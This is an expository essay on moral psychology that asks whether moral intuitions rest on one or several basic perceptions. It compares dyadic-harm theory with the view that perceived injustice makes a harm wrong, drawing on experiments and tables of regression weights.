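# Can moral intuitions be reduced to a few basic perceptions?

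## What it means to see an action as to be done or not to be done

Some moral judgments arrive quickly and without apparent effort. A person hears of a theft, or of someone who walked past an accident, and it seems plain at once that this must not be done, or that something else had to be done. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about what these judgments rest on. Some hold that they all rest on a single perception, for instance that somebody came to harm. Others think there are several such perceptions, and a few doubt that any short list could account for them all. The question also interests computer scientists, because a short list would make moral judgments much easier to model.

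### Verdicts

A verdict is the judgment that an action is required, permitted or forbidden. In deontic logic, the branch of logic that covers obligation and permission, any one of these notions can define the other two. An action is permitted exactly when it is not forbidden, and required exactly when not doing it is forbidden. Ordinary speakers, however, don't treat "permitted" and "not forbidden" as the same thing. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, the psychologist Malle (2021) notes that survey answers shift with the choice between the two wordings.

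In a passage of his *Ethics* (1977), reproduced in the Harvard lecture handout *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), the philosopher J. L. Mackie wrote that if there were objective principles of right and wrong, any wrong course of action would have "not-to-be-doneness somehow built into it". Mackie thought that we ascribe this kind of authority when we use ordinary moral words, but that nothing in the world has it. He argued that a property with a demand built into it would be unlike anything else we know of, and that we would need a special faculty to detect it.

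The encyclopedia entry *The Argument from Queerness* reviews several replies that philosophers have given to Mackie. One compares value to colour. Being red may consist in looking red under standard conditions, and being valuable may likewise consist in appearing valuable to competent judges in favourable circumstances. Another reply is that we grasp elementary truths of logic without inferring them from anything, and nobody thinks this requires a mysterious faculty. The psychological question can be studied without settling this debate. Even if Mackie is right and no act has the property of being to be done or not to be done, acts still strike people as having it, and one can ask which impressions produce this effect. "Perception", in this psychological sense, means an impression that somebody forms of an act, which may be mistaken.

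### Intuitions

A moral intuition is a verdict that comes to mind without awareness of having reasoned to it. This definition follows Haidt (2001). *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* describes moral intuition as the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment, together with a feeling of good or bad, without awareness of having searched, weighed evidence or drawn an inference. Haidt's "moral judgment" is broader than a verdict because it includes any evaluation of a person's actions or character against virtues that a culture treats as obligatory. In some health-conscious circles, for example, eating a cheeseburger can count against a person.

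He contrasts intuition with reasoning, which has steps, at least some of them conscious. He counts intuition, reasoning and the appraisals inside emotions all as forms of cognition, so he warns against reading this as a contrast between emotion and thought. The process behind an intuition may therefore be elaborate, even though only its result reaches awareness. People's own accounts of why an act is wrong are thus weak evidence about what made it seem wrong to them, which is why so much of the research relies on experiments in which psychologists change the case and see whether people judge it differently.

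Intuitions that something is forbidden are easier to find than intuitions that something is required. Malle grants that some prohibitions may be intuitive, because a long history of punishment has made certain actions feel aversive. He suggests that requirements often go against what a person would spontaneously do, such as walk straight up to the counter instead of waiting in line, or break a tiresome promise. All his examples are duties that burden the agent, and the duty to pull a child out of a pond may well be different. He also observes that psychologists have studied negative judgments far more than positive ones, so most of the evidence is about seeing actions as not to be done.

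### An owner and two contracts

Kürthy and Sousa (2024), in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, wrote the following case, lightly adapted here, for an experiment on unfairness. Mark owns a small firm that is doing extremely well. He has five employees on one-year contracts, which he is free to renew or not. Two of them, Georgie and Pitt, have worked exceptionally hard and played an important part in the firm's success. Mark works out that if he lets their contracts lapse and buys new software, the firm will become slightly more profitable. He does so, knowing that they enjoy the work, that the news will distress them and that they will need some time to find similar jobs.

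The case involves agency, because Mark's decision about the contracts is deliberate and he thinks it over first. It involves harm in the narrow sense of pain, suffering or loss of wellbeing, because two people are distressed and have to look for work. Mark is also responsible, since the outcome depends on his choice, and he foresaw it and could have prevented it. There is unfairness too, or at least the appearance of it, because the people who helped build the success bear the loss while the owner, who is already doing well, takes a small gain. A reader might also notice ingratitude, or that Mark breaks no agreement. We cannot tell from the story alone which of these features an observer's verdict depends on.

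Malle lists four meanings of "responsibility": causing something, having an obligation, being capable of moral decisions, and deserving blame. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, objects that the word lacks clear moral content when it means causation and otherwise repeats what "blame" already expresses. Someone who calls Mark responsible might mean only that his decision led to two people losing their jobs, or that he owed his staff better, or that he deserves reproach. An experimenter who asks participants how responsible Mark is cannot tell which of these meanings they had in mind.

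### Four kinds of judgment about the owner

Studies of "moral judgment" have measured very different things. Malle sorts these judgments into four classes, which differ in their usual object and in how much information a perceiver has to process. The times are his estimates, and he considers some of the other entries speculative.

| Class | Usual object | What the perceiver takes in | Time | A remark about Mark |
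|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Anything | Behaviour or outcome | 0.3–0.6 s | "That's bad." |
| Norm judgment | An intentional action not yet performed | The action | Unknown | "He mustn't let them go." |
| Wrongness judgment | An intentional action already performed | The action and the agent's mental states | 0.8 s | "It was wrong to let them go." |
| Blame judgment | A person, for an intentional action, or for unintentional behaviour and its outcome | Outcome, causation, intention, other mental states, preventability | 1.6 s | "He deserves a lot of blame for this." |

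Strictly speaking, a verdict is a norm judgment. Most experiments that bear on basic perceptions ask instead whether something already done was wrong, and it is natural to read the answer as a verdict made after the event. But a judgment of wrongness can differ from a norm judgment when the agent has a good reason. Hurting one's daughter is in general forbidden, but in Malle's example a father does nothing wrong when he hurts her by pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. Wrongness, which is a property of the action, also differs from blame, which is directed at the person and can extend to accidents that the person should have prevented.

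Evaluation and wrongness separate fairly clearly in one experiment that Malle describes. Linke (2012) asked people about a theft of clothing worth $1,000, committed by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. People's ratings of how bad the theft was varied with how close they were to the thief, but their ratings of how morally wrong it was did not. The evidence that permissibility and wrongness differ is mixed. Malle and colleagues (2015) used a version of the trolley dilemma, in which a person can divert a runaway train from a track where it would kill five people to one where it would kill one. Of the participants asked about permissibility, 65% said that diverting the train was permissible. If "wrong" simply meant "not permissible", about 35% of another group should have called diverting it wrong, but 49% did. Other researchers, however, found nearly identical ratings for "wrong", "forbidden"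 and "blameworthy". Malle answers that those studies asked about actions already performed and used rating scales, which may have led people to treat the questions as alike, though he concedes that nobody has yet run the full comparison.

This mixing makes it harder to compare kinds of wrong. Researchers nearly always ask about permissibility in moral dilemmas, about wrongness for purity offences, and about blame or punishment for harm and injustice. If purity offences appear to follow their own rules, that may be partly because researchers asked a different question about them.

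It is also unclear which of the four classes an intuition belongs to. An evaluation is fast enough, but at a third of a second it cannot draw on Mark's reasons. A blame judgment draws on those reasons and much else, so it looks less like an intuition. Malle proposes to stop looking for the right class and to treat speed, automaticity and hidden origin as properties that any of these judgments may have to some degree. That seems better, since it separates how people reach a judgment from what the judgment consists of.

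### What a basic element could be

An appraisal is a perceiver's impression that an action has a feature relevant to the verdict, such as causing pain or being unfair. The term comes from research on emotion, where appraisals help explain why the same event angers one person and leaves another calm. An appraisal differs from three other things that writers also call the elements or foundations of morality.

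An appraisal of a case differs from a feature of the case, a value and a mental operation. Georgie and Pitt lose their jobs whether or not anyone notices, which makes the loss a feature of the case. The appraisal that they suffer exists only in an observer, and two observers of the same facts can differ about it. A value is a standard that someone holds even when no case is in view. A manager may prize loyalty above everything and still see nothing disloyal in letting a fixed-term contract run out. Mental operations include inferring what Mark intended, comparing what the two employees put in with what they got, and applying a rule. Guglielmo draws a related distinction between the information that guides moral judgments and the processes that generate them. Finding out about the information does not settle what the processes are, or vice versa. He compares this to the difference between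 the direction of a journey and the means of transport.

Much apparent disagreement comes from confusing these senses. A survey in which people rank fairness high is evidence about their values, but it doesn't show whether an impression of unfairness moved them when they judged Mark. Likewise, the claim that harm is basic may mean that wrong acts actually do damage, that they look damaging, that people care most about preventing damage, or that the mind has some process for detecting it. Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others.

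A basic perception is an appraisal that helps produce verdicts and is not made up of other moral appraisals. Monism is the view that all moral judgments rest on one basic perception, and pluralism is the view that they rest on several, none reducible to another. The second condition in the definition of a basic perception is harder to meet. If seeing Mark's decision as unfair were nothing more than seeing that it hurts people, the perception of unfairness would affect verdicts without being basic.

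### Four tests

A candidate for a basic perception should pass four tests.

We must be able to tell the candidate perception apart from its rivals. Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2019), in *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?*, criticize earlier research for not separating appraisals of harm from appraisals of injustice. When asked whether Mark harmed his employees in the contracts case, one person may say yes because the employees are distressed and another because he treated them shabbily, but the experimenter records the same answer for both.

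The verdict must also change when only the candidate changes, since a correlation between the two is not enough. Haidt discusses a study by Turiel and colleagues (1991) in which people who believed that life begins at conception were generally the ones who opposed abortion. The researchers concluded that the belief led to the judgment. Haidt points out that the data fit the opposite order equally well, in which people first have a gut feeling about abortion and then use the belief to support it. To test unfairness on Mark's decision, one would keep the lost jobs, the distress and his foresight the same and change only what the two employees deserve. That is difficult to do cleanly, because readers fill in whatever a story leaves out, and changing one appraisal can change others too.

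A reduction must also cover the whole range of wrongs, from assault to tax fraud to insulting the dead. A monist needs one perception that is present in all of them and that also explains why many similar-looking acts, such as a boxer hurting an opponent, are not wrong. A pluralist can let each perception cover part of the range, as long as the list leaves nothing out, but a list that grows with every awkward case explains very little.

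Finally, the perception should recur across cultures, even if they don't all condemn the same acts. Two societies may disagree about whether Mark owes his staff anything and still both respond to unfairness when they see it. This is hard to test because, as Kürthy and Sousa remark, English expressions such as "morally wrong" have several meanings and no equivalent in many languages.

Failing some of these tests matters more than failing others. A candidate that nobody can tell apart from its rivals, or that doesn't affect the verdict, has no good claim to be basic. One that covers only some wrongs can't be the single basic perception that monism requires, but it could be one of the several that pluralism allows. One that appears in only some societies might still be basic for the people who live there.

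### The rival answers

Schein and Gray (2018) argue in *The theory of dyadic morality* that acts seem wrong when they seem harmful, and that acts people condemn come to seem harmful in turn. *The Moral Domain* (2025), a handbook chapter, restates this view and emphasizes how flexibly cultures perceive harm. Kürthy and Sousa reply that harm becomes wrong when the person who causes it seems unjust in doing so, though they reject the label of monists and allow for wrongs that have nothing to do with injustice. Pluralism draws partly on anthropological fieldwork by Richard Shweder and colleagues, who, as *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* recounts, found three themes in moral talk: autonomy, community and divinity. Moral foundations theory later added loyalty, authority and purity to harm and fairness. Piazza, summarizing his group's experiments, also favours pluralism but finds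 that some of those five foundations add little, and he stresses that one act can strike the same person as harmful, unjust and disrespectful at once. John Mikhail thinks the mind applies rules to the structure of an action, much as it applies a grammar to a sentence. Edward Royzman and Samuel Borislow (2022) reject the search for a common template because they think judgments of wrongdoing are "far too capricious, complex, conflicting, and context-dependent" to fit one.

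## The view that wrongness is perceived harm

The psychologist Kurt Gray and various co-authors developed the best-known monist answer, the theory of dyadic morality. They think people have a single mental template of an immoral act and condemn other acts in proportion to how closely they resemble it. The template is dyadic harm, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient.

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, compare the template to the idea of a dog. The word "dog" brings to mind a furry, barking animal with a tail, although some dogs have no fur, some have no tail, and basenjis don't bark. Likewise, an act can seem immoral without a typical villain and victim, but the closer it comes to having them, the worse it should seem. In an example with a made-up verb, people who read that a man "intentionally gished the little girl, who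 cried" judge at once that he did something immoral, without knowing what he did. The pattern of agent and victim is evidently enough for people to judge an act immoral, though the example doesn't show whether every such judgment needs it.

### The parts of dyadic harm

Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, name intention, causation and suffering among the elements from which people everywhere construct harm. Weakening any of these should make an act seem less wrong. *The Affective Harm Account* compares child abuse with an accident, which involves less agency, with a failed attempt, which does less damage, and with graffiti on concrete, which has hardly any victim who can suffer. The clarity of the causal link matters too. Paharia and colleagues (2009) found that people condemn a drug company less if it sells a life-saving medicine to another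 firm that raises the price than if it raises the price itself.

All of these elements are matters of perception. Nobody can look into another mind to check for an intention or a pain, and observers can only infer that one event caused another. Suppose people in a town fall ill from arsenic in the water thirty years after the local mine closed. They have suffered harm in the narrow sense wherever the arsenic came from, but observers perceive dyadic harm only if they blame the mining company and not the local geology. Perceptions of the patient can vary just as much. The writer Jonathan Safran Foer interviewed two turkey farmers, one of whom saw his caged birds purely in economic terms, while the other believed his had a rich mental life and hated the thought of hurting them. If harm is a perception, researchers can't make an act harmless by writing into the story that nobody got hurt, and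 much of the dispute about taboo acts such as secret incest depends on whether they can.

Perceived harm also comes in degrees. Schein and Gray (2015) timed people as they classed acts as harmful. Murder and rape took about 600 milliseconds, adultery and abuse about 700, prostitution and lying about 800, and disrespect and gossip about 850. The times for classing acts as immoral followed a similar gradient, and people answered the question about harm at least as quickly as the one about immorality. This makes it hard to dismiss harm as a justification people think up afterwards. But the times don't prove that the impression of harm comes first, since both answers could depend on something else.

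In another of their studies, described in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, people named the first immoral act that came to mind. More than 90% named a harmful one, such as murder or abuse. This is good evidence that harmful acts are the typical wrongs, but there may be less typical wrongs that don't involve harm, just as penguins are birds even though they are less typical than robins.

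### A broken norm and a bad feeling

According to the theory, people morally condemn an act when it seems harmful, breaks a norm and arouses negative feeling. Gray's group compares these three conditions to the heat, oxygen and fuel that a fire needs. Giving a stranger a million dollars breaks a norm, but people don't condemn it because nobody feels bad about it. An adult who spits into his own soup at a restaurant and then eats it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but the act lacks the force of a moral wrong. The theory attributes this to the lack of a victim. Hurting someone usually also breaks a norm and upsets those who witness it.

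Perceived harm doesn't always make an act seem wrong. Someone who injures an attacker in self-defence intentionally harms a vulnerable person, and Gray and his co-authors treat this as a case with a mitigating feature. If the injury is acceptable because it breaks no norm, then whether a harm is wrong depends on a norm, and a complete theory would have to specify which one.

In *The Affective Harm Account*, Gray and a different group of co-authors report a double-blind experiment on the role of feeling in moral judgment. Healthy young adults took either propranolol, a drug that dampens bodily arousal, or a placebo, and then judged everyday offences such as lying and unusual ones such as sex with a corpse. The drug had no direct effect on their moral judgments. Perceived harm predicted those judgments in all the scenarios, whereas ratings of how disgusting an act was mattered mostly in the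 unusual ones. Negative feeling therefore seems to affect moral judgment as an impression of the act, and much less as bodily arousal.

### Minds that act and minds that feel

The template's agent and patient correspond to two ways people think about minds. In 2007 Heather Gray of Harvard University and her colleagues, among them Kurt Gray, published an online survey of more than 2,000 people. According to *Two dimensions of mind perception*, in Science News, participants compared characters two at a time on one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or planning. The characters included God, ordinary adults, a fetus, a dead person and a man in a persistent vegetative state.

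The researchers then worked out which capacities rose and fell together from one character to the next. Two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variance in the ratings. They called one "experience", which covers hunger, fear, pain, rage and joy, and the other "agency", which covers self-control, memory, planning and thought. Participants rated ordinary adults high on both and the dead person low on both. They saw God as an agent with little capacity to feel. They rated the fetus and the man in the vegetative state low on agency and in the middle on experience. As the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007) suggests, the middling experience ratings are probably because people disagree about whether such beings feel anything.

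Survey respondents also tended to think that characters deserved more rights if they seemed to have more experience, and were more responsible for what they did if they seemed to have more agency. Gray and colleagues conclude that agency qualifies a being as a moral agent and experience qualifies it as a moral patient. For example, we protect a puppy but don't blame it, while we hold a corporation responsible but grant it few rights.

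Later studies linked these perceptions to conduct. People with higher psychopathy scores ascribed less experience to adults, children and animals. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave some participants beef jerky and others cashews, and those who ate the jerky then ascribed less mind to cows. They had learned nothing new about cows, so the wish to be innocent presumably affected their judgment. This supports a link between minds and morality, but it also means that moral concerns can shape perceptions of minds as well as result from them.

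The number of dimensions is less certain. Experience alone accounted for 88% of the variance in the original survey, and when Williams and Bliss-Moreau asked about 40 entities in *Expanding the Mind Club*, they found that a single dimension fitted best. This result probably does not refute dyadic morality. The theory requires people to distinguish the one who acts from the one who suffers in a particular event, and they may do that even if they rank minds in general on a single dimension.

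### One template, different victims

If everybody uses the same template, moral disagreement must come from how people fill it in. Shweder and colleagues (1997) described Brahmins in India who strongly condemn a son for eating chicken after his father's funeral. They believe that the meal interrupts the cleansing of the father's "death pollution" and condemns him to eternal suffering, so for them the act has a victim, even if an outsider may see only a breach of diet. Gray and his co-authors accordingly call themselves pluralists about values, while holding that the perception of harm underlies all of those values.

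In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to American politics across twelve studies. They measured "assumptions of vulnerability", beliefs about who is especially open to victimization, harm and mistreatment. The targets of these beliefs formed four clusters: the environment, "the othered" (marginalized groups such as immigrants and transgender people), the powerful (such as police officers and CEOs) and the divine. Three of the studies were preliminary. The table sets out the other nine as described in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026).

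| Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Rate the immorality of six political scenarios, such as students burning an American flag, and the vulnerability of each target | Perceived vulnerability predicted the moral judgments better than political orientation did |
| 932, then 1,832 religious Americans | Rate the vulnerability of targets from the four clusters | Liberals gave higher ratings to the environment and the othered, conservatives to the powerful and the divine |
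| 920 | Rate the targets twice, a week apart | The ratings were highly stable |
| 484 | Take a position on eight disputed issues and complete a measure of moral foundations | Vulnerability explained positions beyond what the foundations explained, most clearly on the environment and marginalized groups |
| 403 | Rate the clusters from abstract definitions, without examples | The same political differences appeared |
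| 278 | See a word flash up, then guess whether an ambiguous symbol stands for something vulnerable | The guesses correlated highly with people's explicit ratings |
| 186 | Choose between real charities | People favoured charities for groups they saw as vulnerable |
| 506 | Read about an executive who refuses money to a homeless person; two of the three groups also wrote about the vulnerability of one of the characters | Judgments of the refusal changed with the character they wrote about |

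Even at the political extremes, both liberals and conservatives rated transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and CEOs. The gap was very large on the far left and smaller on the far right.

Most of these results are correlations, which we would also find if people first took sides and then described those they sided with as vulnerable. The experiment with the executive is better evidence. Writing about the homeless person's vulnerability made the refusal seem more wrong, as the theory predicts, but writing about the executive's vulnerability made it seem less wrong. The theory needs a further assumption to explain the second result, because the executive is the agent. Gray and colleagues propose moral typecasting, the tendency to see someone as either an agent or a patient, which would make an executive who can be hurt look less like a culprit. A simpler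 explanation would be that people with troubles of their own seem to owe others less.

Co-author Daniela Goya-Tocchetto argues in the University at Buffalo's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026) that efforts to reduce political conflict may work better if they address perceptions of vulnerability rather than people's values. That is a reasonable hope, but the experiment changed opinions about one selfish executive, not about immigration or policing. The samples were also American and mostly White.

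### When poor health becomes a moral matter

Health is a useful test because people can regard the same habit as a private choice or as a wrong. Many people saw smoking as a personal matter until it became clear that secondhand smoke harms children. In *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 2,055 participants in all. They first used the answers of 498 Americans to build a questionnaire about the harm poor health does to oneself, to particular other people, and to society.

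In the second study, 700 people answered questions such as how immoral they felt it was to be unhealthy. Perceived harm to other people strongly predicted how much they moralized health, with a standardized coefficient of 0.50. This means that people who differed by one standard deviation in perceived harm to others differed on average by half a standard deviation in moralization, with everything else in the model equal. The coefficients were 0.00 for harm to oneself, 0.05 for harm to society and 0.01 for sensitivity to disgust, and none of these was statistically significant.

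The researchers expected all three kinds of harm to matter. People in the first study agreed most strongly that poor health harms oneself and least strongly that it harms others, yet only harm to others predicted moralization. This result fits a template with two people in it. It fits poorly with the looser claim that whatever seems to cause suffering seems wrong, and with the suggestion that damage to "society" can stand in for a victim.

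A third study found that harm to others also predicted moral views of particular issues, such as smoking and healthy eating. In the last two studies, the researchers varied how much a health behaviour harmed other people, and participants moralized it more when it did more harm. In the fourth study, disgust had no effect of its own. These experiments support a causal role for harm much better than the questionnaire does, at least for habits that people don't already have a fixed moral view about.

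### Mark's decision as dyadic harm

The theory predicts that people will find it moderately wrong for Mark, the owner, to let the two contracts lapse. He is clearly an agent, and Georgie and Pitt can suffer, though as adults with agency they seem less vulnerable than children would. The harm is real but probably temporary, and Mark causes it rather indirectly, by not renewing the contracts. He breaks no agreement, although he may violate a norm of gratitude.

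Observers could share the template and still disagree about Mark. Someone who thinks that good workers soon find new jobs will see little harm, while someone who has been out of work for a year may see a great deal. A third person might think small firms are fragile and see Mark as the one at risk. The verdict should also change with the story, so that his decision seems worse if Pitt has a sick child to support and nearly harmless if both employees already have better offers.

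### Does "harm" just mean "wrong"?

The theory holds that people perceive a victim even in acts that seem to have none, such as burning a flag, so "harmful" may just be another word for "wrong". If it is, people would see harm in whatever they condemned, and no observation could count against the theory.

Gray and his co-authors answer that dyadic harm, which requires an agent, a patient and damage, is much more specific than badness. An unavoidable car crash is bad but doesn't fit the definition. They also accept that people could in principle condemn an act in which they perceive no harm. They predict that such judgments are rare and unstable and take effort to maintain, and this prediction could turn out to be false.

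This deals with the definition, but a study's result can still be circular, depending on how the researchers measured harm. When they change one fact in a story, such as whether a habit endangers other people, and then ask for a moral judgment, the result is not circular. Questionnaires are more vulnerable to this problem. Womick and colleagues asked about vulnerability to mistreatment, among other things, and mistreating people means treating them wrongly. The scale that Pratt and colleagues used included the statement that unhealthy people "tend to act harmfully" toward others, which is close to a criticism. Participants may agree with such items because they disapprove. Gray's group also expects this effect and calls it dyadic completion.

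A second difficulty arises if we suppose that Georgie and Pitt had idled through the year. They would be just as distressed, and Mark would foresee it just as clearly, but most people would surely find his decision easier to accept. Gray's group, which lists deservingness among the influences on perceived suffering, can reply that observers perceive less suffering when they think someone deserves it. But then the perception of harm already depends on a judgment about what people deserve, so it would not be basic.

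## The view that unfairness makes a harm wrong

People accept many harms. A judge sends a burglar to prison, a boxer knocks out an opponent, and a student who needs time for her work leaves a boyfriend who is fond of her. Each of them knowingly causes suffering, yet few observers would say that any of them did wrong. Piazza and colleagues add painful animal tests for a vaccine, which are more controversial but which many people still accept. Something other than suffering must separate the harms people condemn from the ones they accept, and it can't be intent alone, because punishment is intentional too.

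Paulo Sousa and Jared Piazza proposed in 2014 that people judge a harmful act morally wrong when they perceive injustice in it. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they give the example of hitting someone, which seems wrong when it is unjust but not when it is self-defence. They call the model deflationary, and the name fits because, on this account, harm alone does not make an act seem wrong.

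*Folk Moral Objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple and a full version of the model. Both are about acts that a perceiver takes to be harmful, and in both "wrong" means objectively wrong, that is, wrong whatever anybody thinks of it. The simple version says that every harm that seems unjust also seems wrong. The full version adds that no harm seems wrong unless it seems unjust. A harm that people find unjust but not wrong would count against both versions, while one they find wrong but not unjust would count only against the full version. Sousa and colleagues test the simple version, but only the full version explains why people don't condemn the boxer, since the simple one allows a harm to seem wrong for some other reason.

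### A fair balance of interests

An act is unjust in this sense when the agent disregards the balance between the interests at stake. Usually this means selfishness, as when a thief puts his own interests above his victim's. But a father who favours one of his children simply because he likes her more is also unjust, even if he gains nothing.

*A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) presents a similar idea of balance in a theory that derives fairness from the way people choose partners. When people can choose whom to hunt or trade with, someone who keeps too much of the proceeds soon has no willing partners, and someone who gives too much away gets exploited. Those who do best share costs and benefits impartially, so that whoever contributes more receives more. Over many generations, this pressure would favour people with an intuitive sense of fairness. It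 would also explain why moral intuitions look as though people had signed a contract about the burdens and gains of living together, although nobody did.

Some field reports fit this account. Among the Chenchu, a hunter-gatherer people, a man known for selfishness or aggression can leave for another group, but he has only two or three to choose from, and eventually none may let him stay. In an experiment with 122 pupils, classmates guessed better than chance how generously the others had acted in an anonymous game, and the more cooperative pupils tended to be friends with one another. So people can often recognize good partners, and good partners tend to find each other. This may help explain why a sense of fairness evolved, but it doesn't show whether people rely on that sense when they judge a harm.

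Kürthy and Sousa take from this theory the idea that we expect people to be impartial, and that what impartiality requires depends on what people deserve. This helps explain why people accept some harms. A prison term can be fair if it matches the crime. Most people would think a year in jail too much for stealing an apple and too little for murder. A boxer who lands a legal punch has earned any advantage it gives him. People also tend to assume that either partner may end a dating relationship at will.

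In a commentary in *From partner choice to equity*, the psychologist Felix Warneken says he thinks that sometimes setting merit aside to help those in need is essential to human fairness. If he is right, this view faces a difficulty, because people can't judge what is fair without noticing who is badly off, and harm becomes part of the perception of unfairness. Mark's decision not to renew the two contracts would probably seem more unfair if Pitt had a sick child, even though Pitt's contribution to the firm would be the same.

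### Ten ratings of the same act

Piazza and colleagues tried to measure injustice and harm separately. They argue that words such as "harmful" and "cruel", which Schein and Gray had used, already suggest that the suffering is unjust, so they asked about pain and wellbeing instead. In each of their four studies, participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong an act was and then how well ten descriptions fitted it. The researchers combined the ten ratings of the descriptions into five indices.

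| Index | Descriptions of the act |
|---|---|
| Injustice | Unjust; unfair; selfish; dishonest |
| Harm | Caused someone pain; negatively affected someone's wellbeing |
| Impurity | Impure; made the participant feel nauseous |
| Disrespect | Disrespectful toward an authority |
| Disloyalty | Involved someone being disloyal to their group |

In the first study, 155 Americans described something wrong they had recently witnessed or heard about. Theft was the most common offence, followed by killing, rudeness and deception. The researchers could classify 138 of the acts and used these to test how well each of the five indices predicted wrongness when all were in the same model. Injustice had a standardized weight of 0.48 and harm 0.29, while the other three weights were not significant. Together the five indices accounted for 59% of the variation in wrongness.

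People seldom recall flag burning or incest when asked about a recent wrong, so the later studies used ten written cases, two for each of the five foundations in moral foundations theory. In one, Abby kicks a dog hard in the head because she doesn't like it. In another, Maria has free time but doesn't help a friend move house, although the friend helped her the month before. The researchers stated the motives so that participants wouldn't invent good reasons for the acts.

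Two groups of Americans and one group of Greek students judged these cases. One American group rated how "morally wrong" the acts were, and the other two groups rated how "wrong" they were. The table gives the weights across all ten cases, from a model that accounts for differences in how harshly participants judge and how bad the acts generally seem.

| Sample | Injustice | Impurity | Harm | Disrespect | Disloyalty |
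|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 206 Americans, "wrong" | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 251 Americans, "morally wrong" | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 414 Greek students, "wrong" | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.02 |

The weights for injustice, impurity and harm were statistically significant in every sample. Disrespect for authority was significant only in the Greek sample, where its weight was larger than that of harm. Disloyalty was not significant in any sample.

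The results vary more when the cases are taken separately. Injustice predicted wrongness in nine of the ten cases in the first American sample, all except consensual incest, and in all ten in the second American and Greek samples. Harm predicted it in three, seven and five cases respectively. When Abby kicked the dog, however, harm had a weight of 0.55 in the first American sample and injustice 0.15. The two were about equal in the second American sample, and injustice was slightly ahead among the Greek students. The averages are therefore weak grounds for concluding that pain hardly matters when someone attacks a helpless animal.

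### What a weight can show

The weights in the table are in points on the rating scale. If two people in the second American sample gave an act the same ratings for impurity, harm, disrespect and disloyalty, but one rated its injustice a point higher, the model would predict that this person rated the act 0.45 points more wrong. A one-point difference in perceived harm, with the other ratings equal, would add only 0.13 points.

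A weight measures how well differences in one rating track differences in another, not how much a perception matters in itself. If everyone who read about an assault gave it the top rating for pain, pain would have no weight, even if it was the reason anyone objected, because it couldn't explain why some people judged the assault more harshly than others. The weights also depend on the choice of cases. An experimenter who wrote ten stories about physical cruelty might well find that harm had the largest weight.

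A weight also doesn't show which impression came first, since Piazza and colleagues, as they acknowledge, measured appraisals without changing them. And when two ratings rise and fall together, the model has trouble separating their contributions. For flag burning, the American ratings of injustice and impurity overlapped so much that the researchers noted the problem. In the second American sample, harm had a negative weight for this case, as if seeing more harm in burning a flag made it seem less wrong. The overlap is a more likely explanation for this result than people actually judging flag burning that way.

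Gray and his co-authors could object that these studies measured harm in the narrow sense and left out the agent that dyadic harm requires. "Selfish" and "dishonest" describe the agent, so the injustice index may have measured part of dyadic harm. The objection has some force, but being selfish or dishonest involves more than acting intentionally. A judge who sentences a burglar acts intentionally but need not be selfish or dishonest.

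### Taking out the word "unjust"

Another objection, from a reviewer of the paper, was that "unjust" is close in meaning to "wrong", so ratings of one could be expected to predict ratings of the other. Sousa and Piazza had themselves suggested that injustice implies wrongdoing. Piazza and colleagues reply that an act can seem wrong without seeming unjust. The second American sample gave consensual incest an average of 5.50 for wrongness but 4.24 for being unjust. The gap was wider among the Greek students, whose averages were 4.94 and 2.78.

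They also repeated the analyses without the word "unjust", which left "unfair", "selfish" and "dishonest" in the index. In the study of recalled offences, the weight of injustice fell from 0.48 to 0.41, while that of harm hardly changed, at 0.30. Across the ten written cases, the weight of injustice fell to 0.35 and 0.34 in the American samples and to 0.46 in the Greek one, while that of harm rose to 0.21, 0.19 and 0.14 respectively. Injustice stayed ahead of harm in every sample, so the objection does not overturn the finding that injustice predicts wrongness better than pain does. However, impurity overtook injustice in both American samples, with weights of 0.43 and 0.36, so the finding that injustice is the strongest of all five predictors does not hold up, at least for Americans.

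Even the shorter index has an advantage, since "selfish" and "dishonest" are criticisms, while "caused someone pain" is closer to a plain description. Choosing different adjectives is unlikely to remove this problem completely. A better method is to change facts that bear on injustice, such as who agreed to what or who earned what, and see whether the verdict changes.

Sousa and colleagues used stories about an invented Amazonian people, the Mamilons. In the second of two experiments, 254 adults read about a Mamilon named Baako, whose own people accept what he does. An outsider thinks his act is wrong regardless of cultural norms, and participants said whether the outsider was correct. When Baako suffocated his healthy child because he found the child unattractive, 92% agreed with the outsider, compared with 37% when the child he suffocated had a deadly, contagious disease and was unlikely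 to survive.

Those two killings differ in harm as well as in justice, because the second also ends the child's suffering. The stabbings are a better comparison. When Baako, an elder, stabbed an innocent young man in the arm to show his power, 81% agreed that it was wrong. Agreement fell to 43% when the stabbing was a rite of passage and to 47% when it punished a robbery. A young man may accept the pain of a ritual more readily, but there is little reason to think being stabbed hurts a robber less. Across these stories, ratings of injustice predicted whether people called the act objectively wrong, but ratings of pain and lost wellbeing did not.

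### Putting oneself first

In 2022 Royzman and Borislow, who reject any common template for wrongness, tested the deflationary model. They treated it as a claim about selfishness, which they defined as putting one's own interest before that of the person one harms. According to Kürthy and Sousa, participants in the study read about people who did this, such as a boxer who hits his opponent to win a competition and a woman who leaves her boyfriend to have more time for her career. The participants agreed that these people had put themselves first but denied that they had done anything morally wrong. Royzman and Borislow concluded that for any proposed link between harm and wrongness, there are many harms that fit it but that people still find acceptable.

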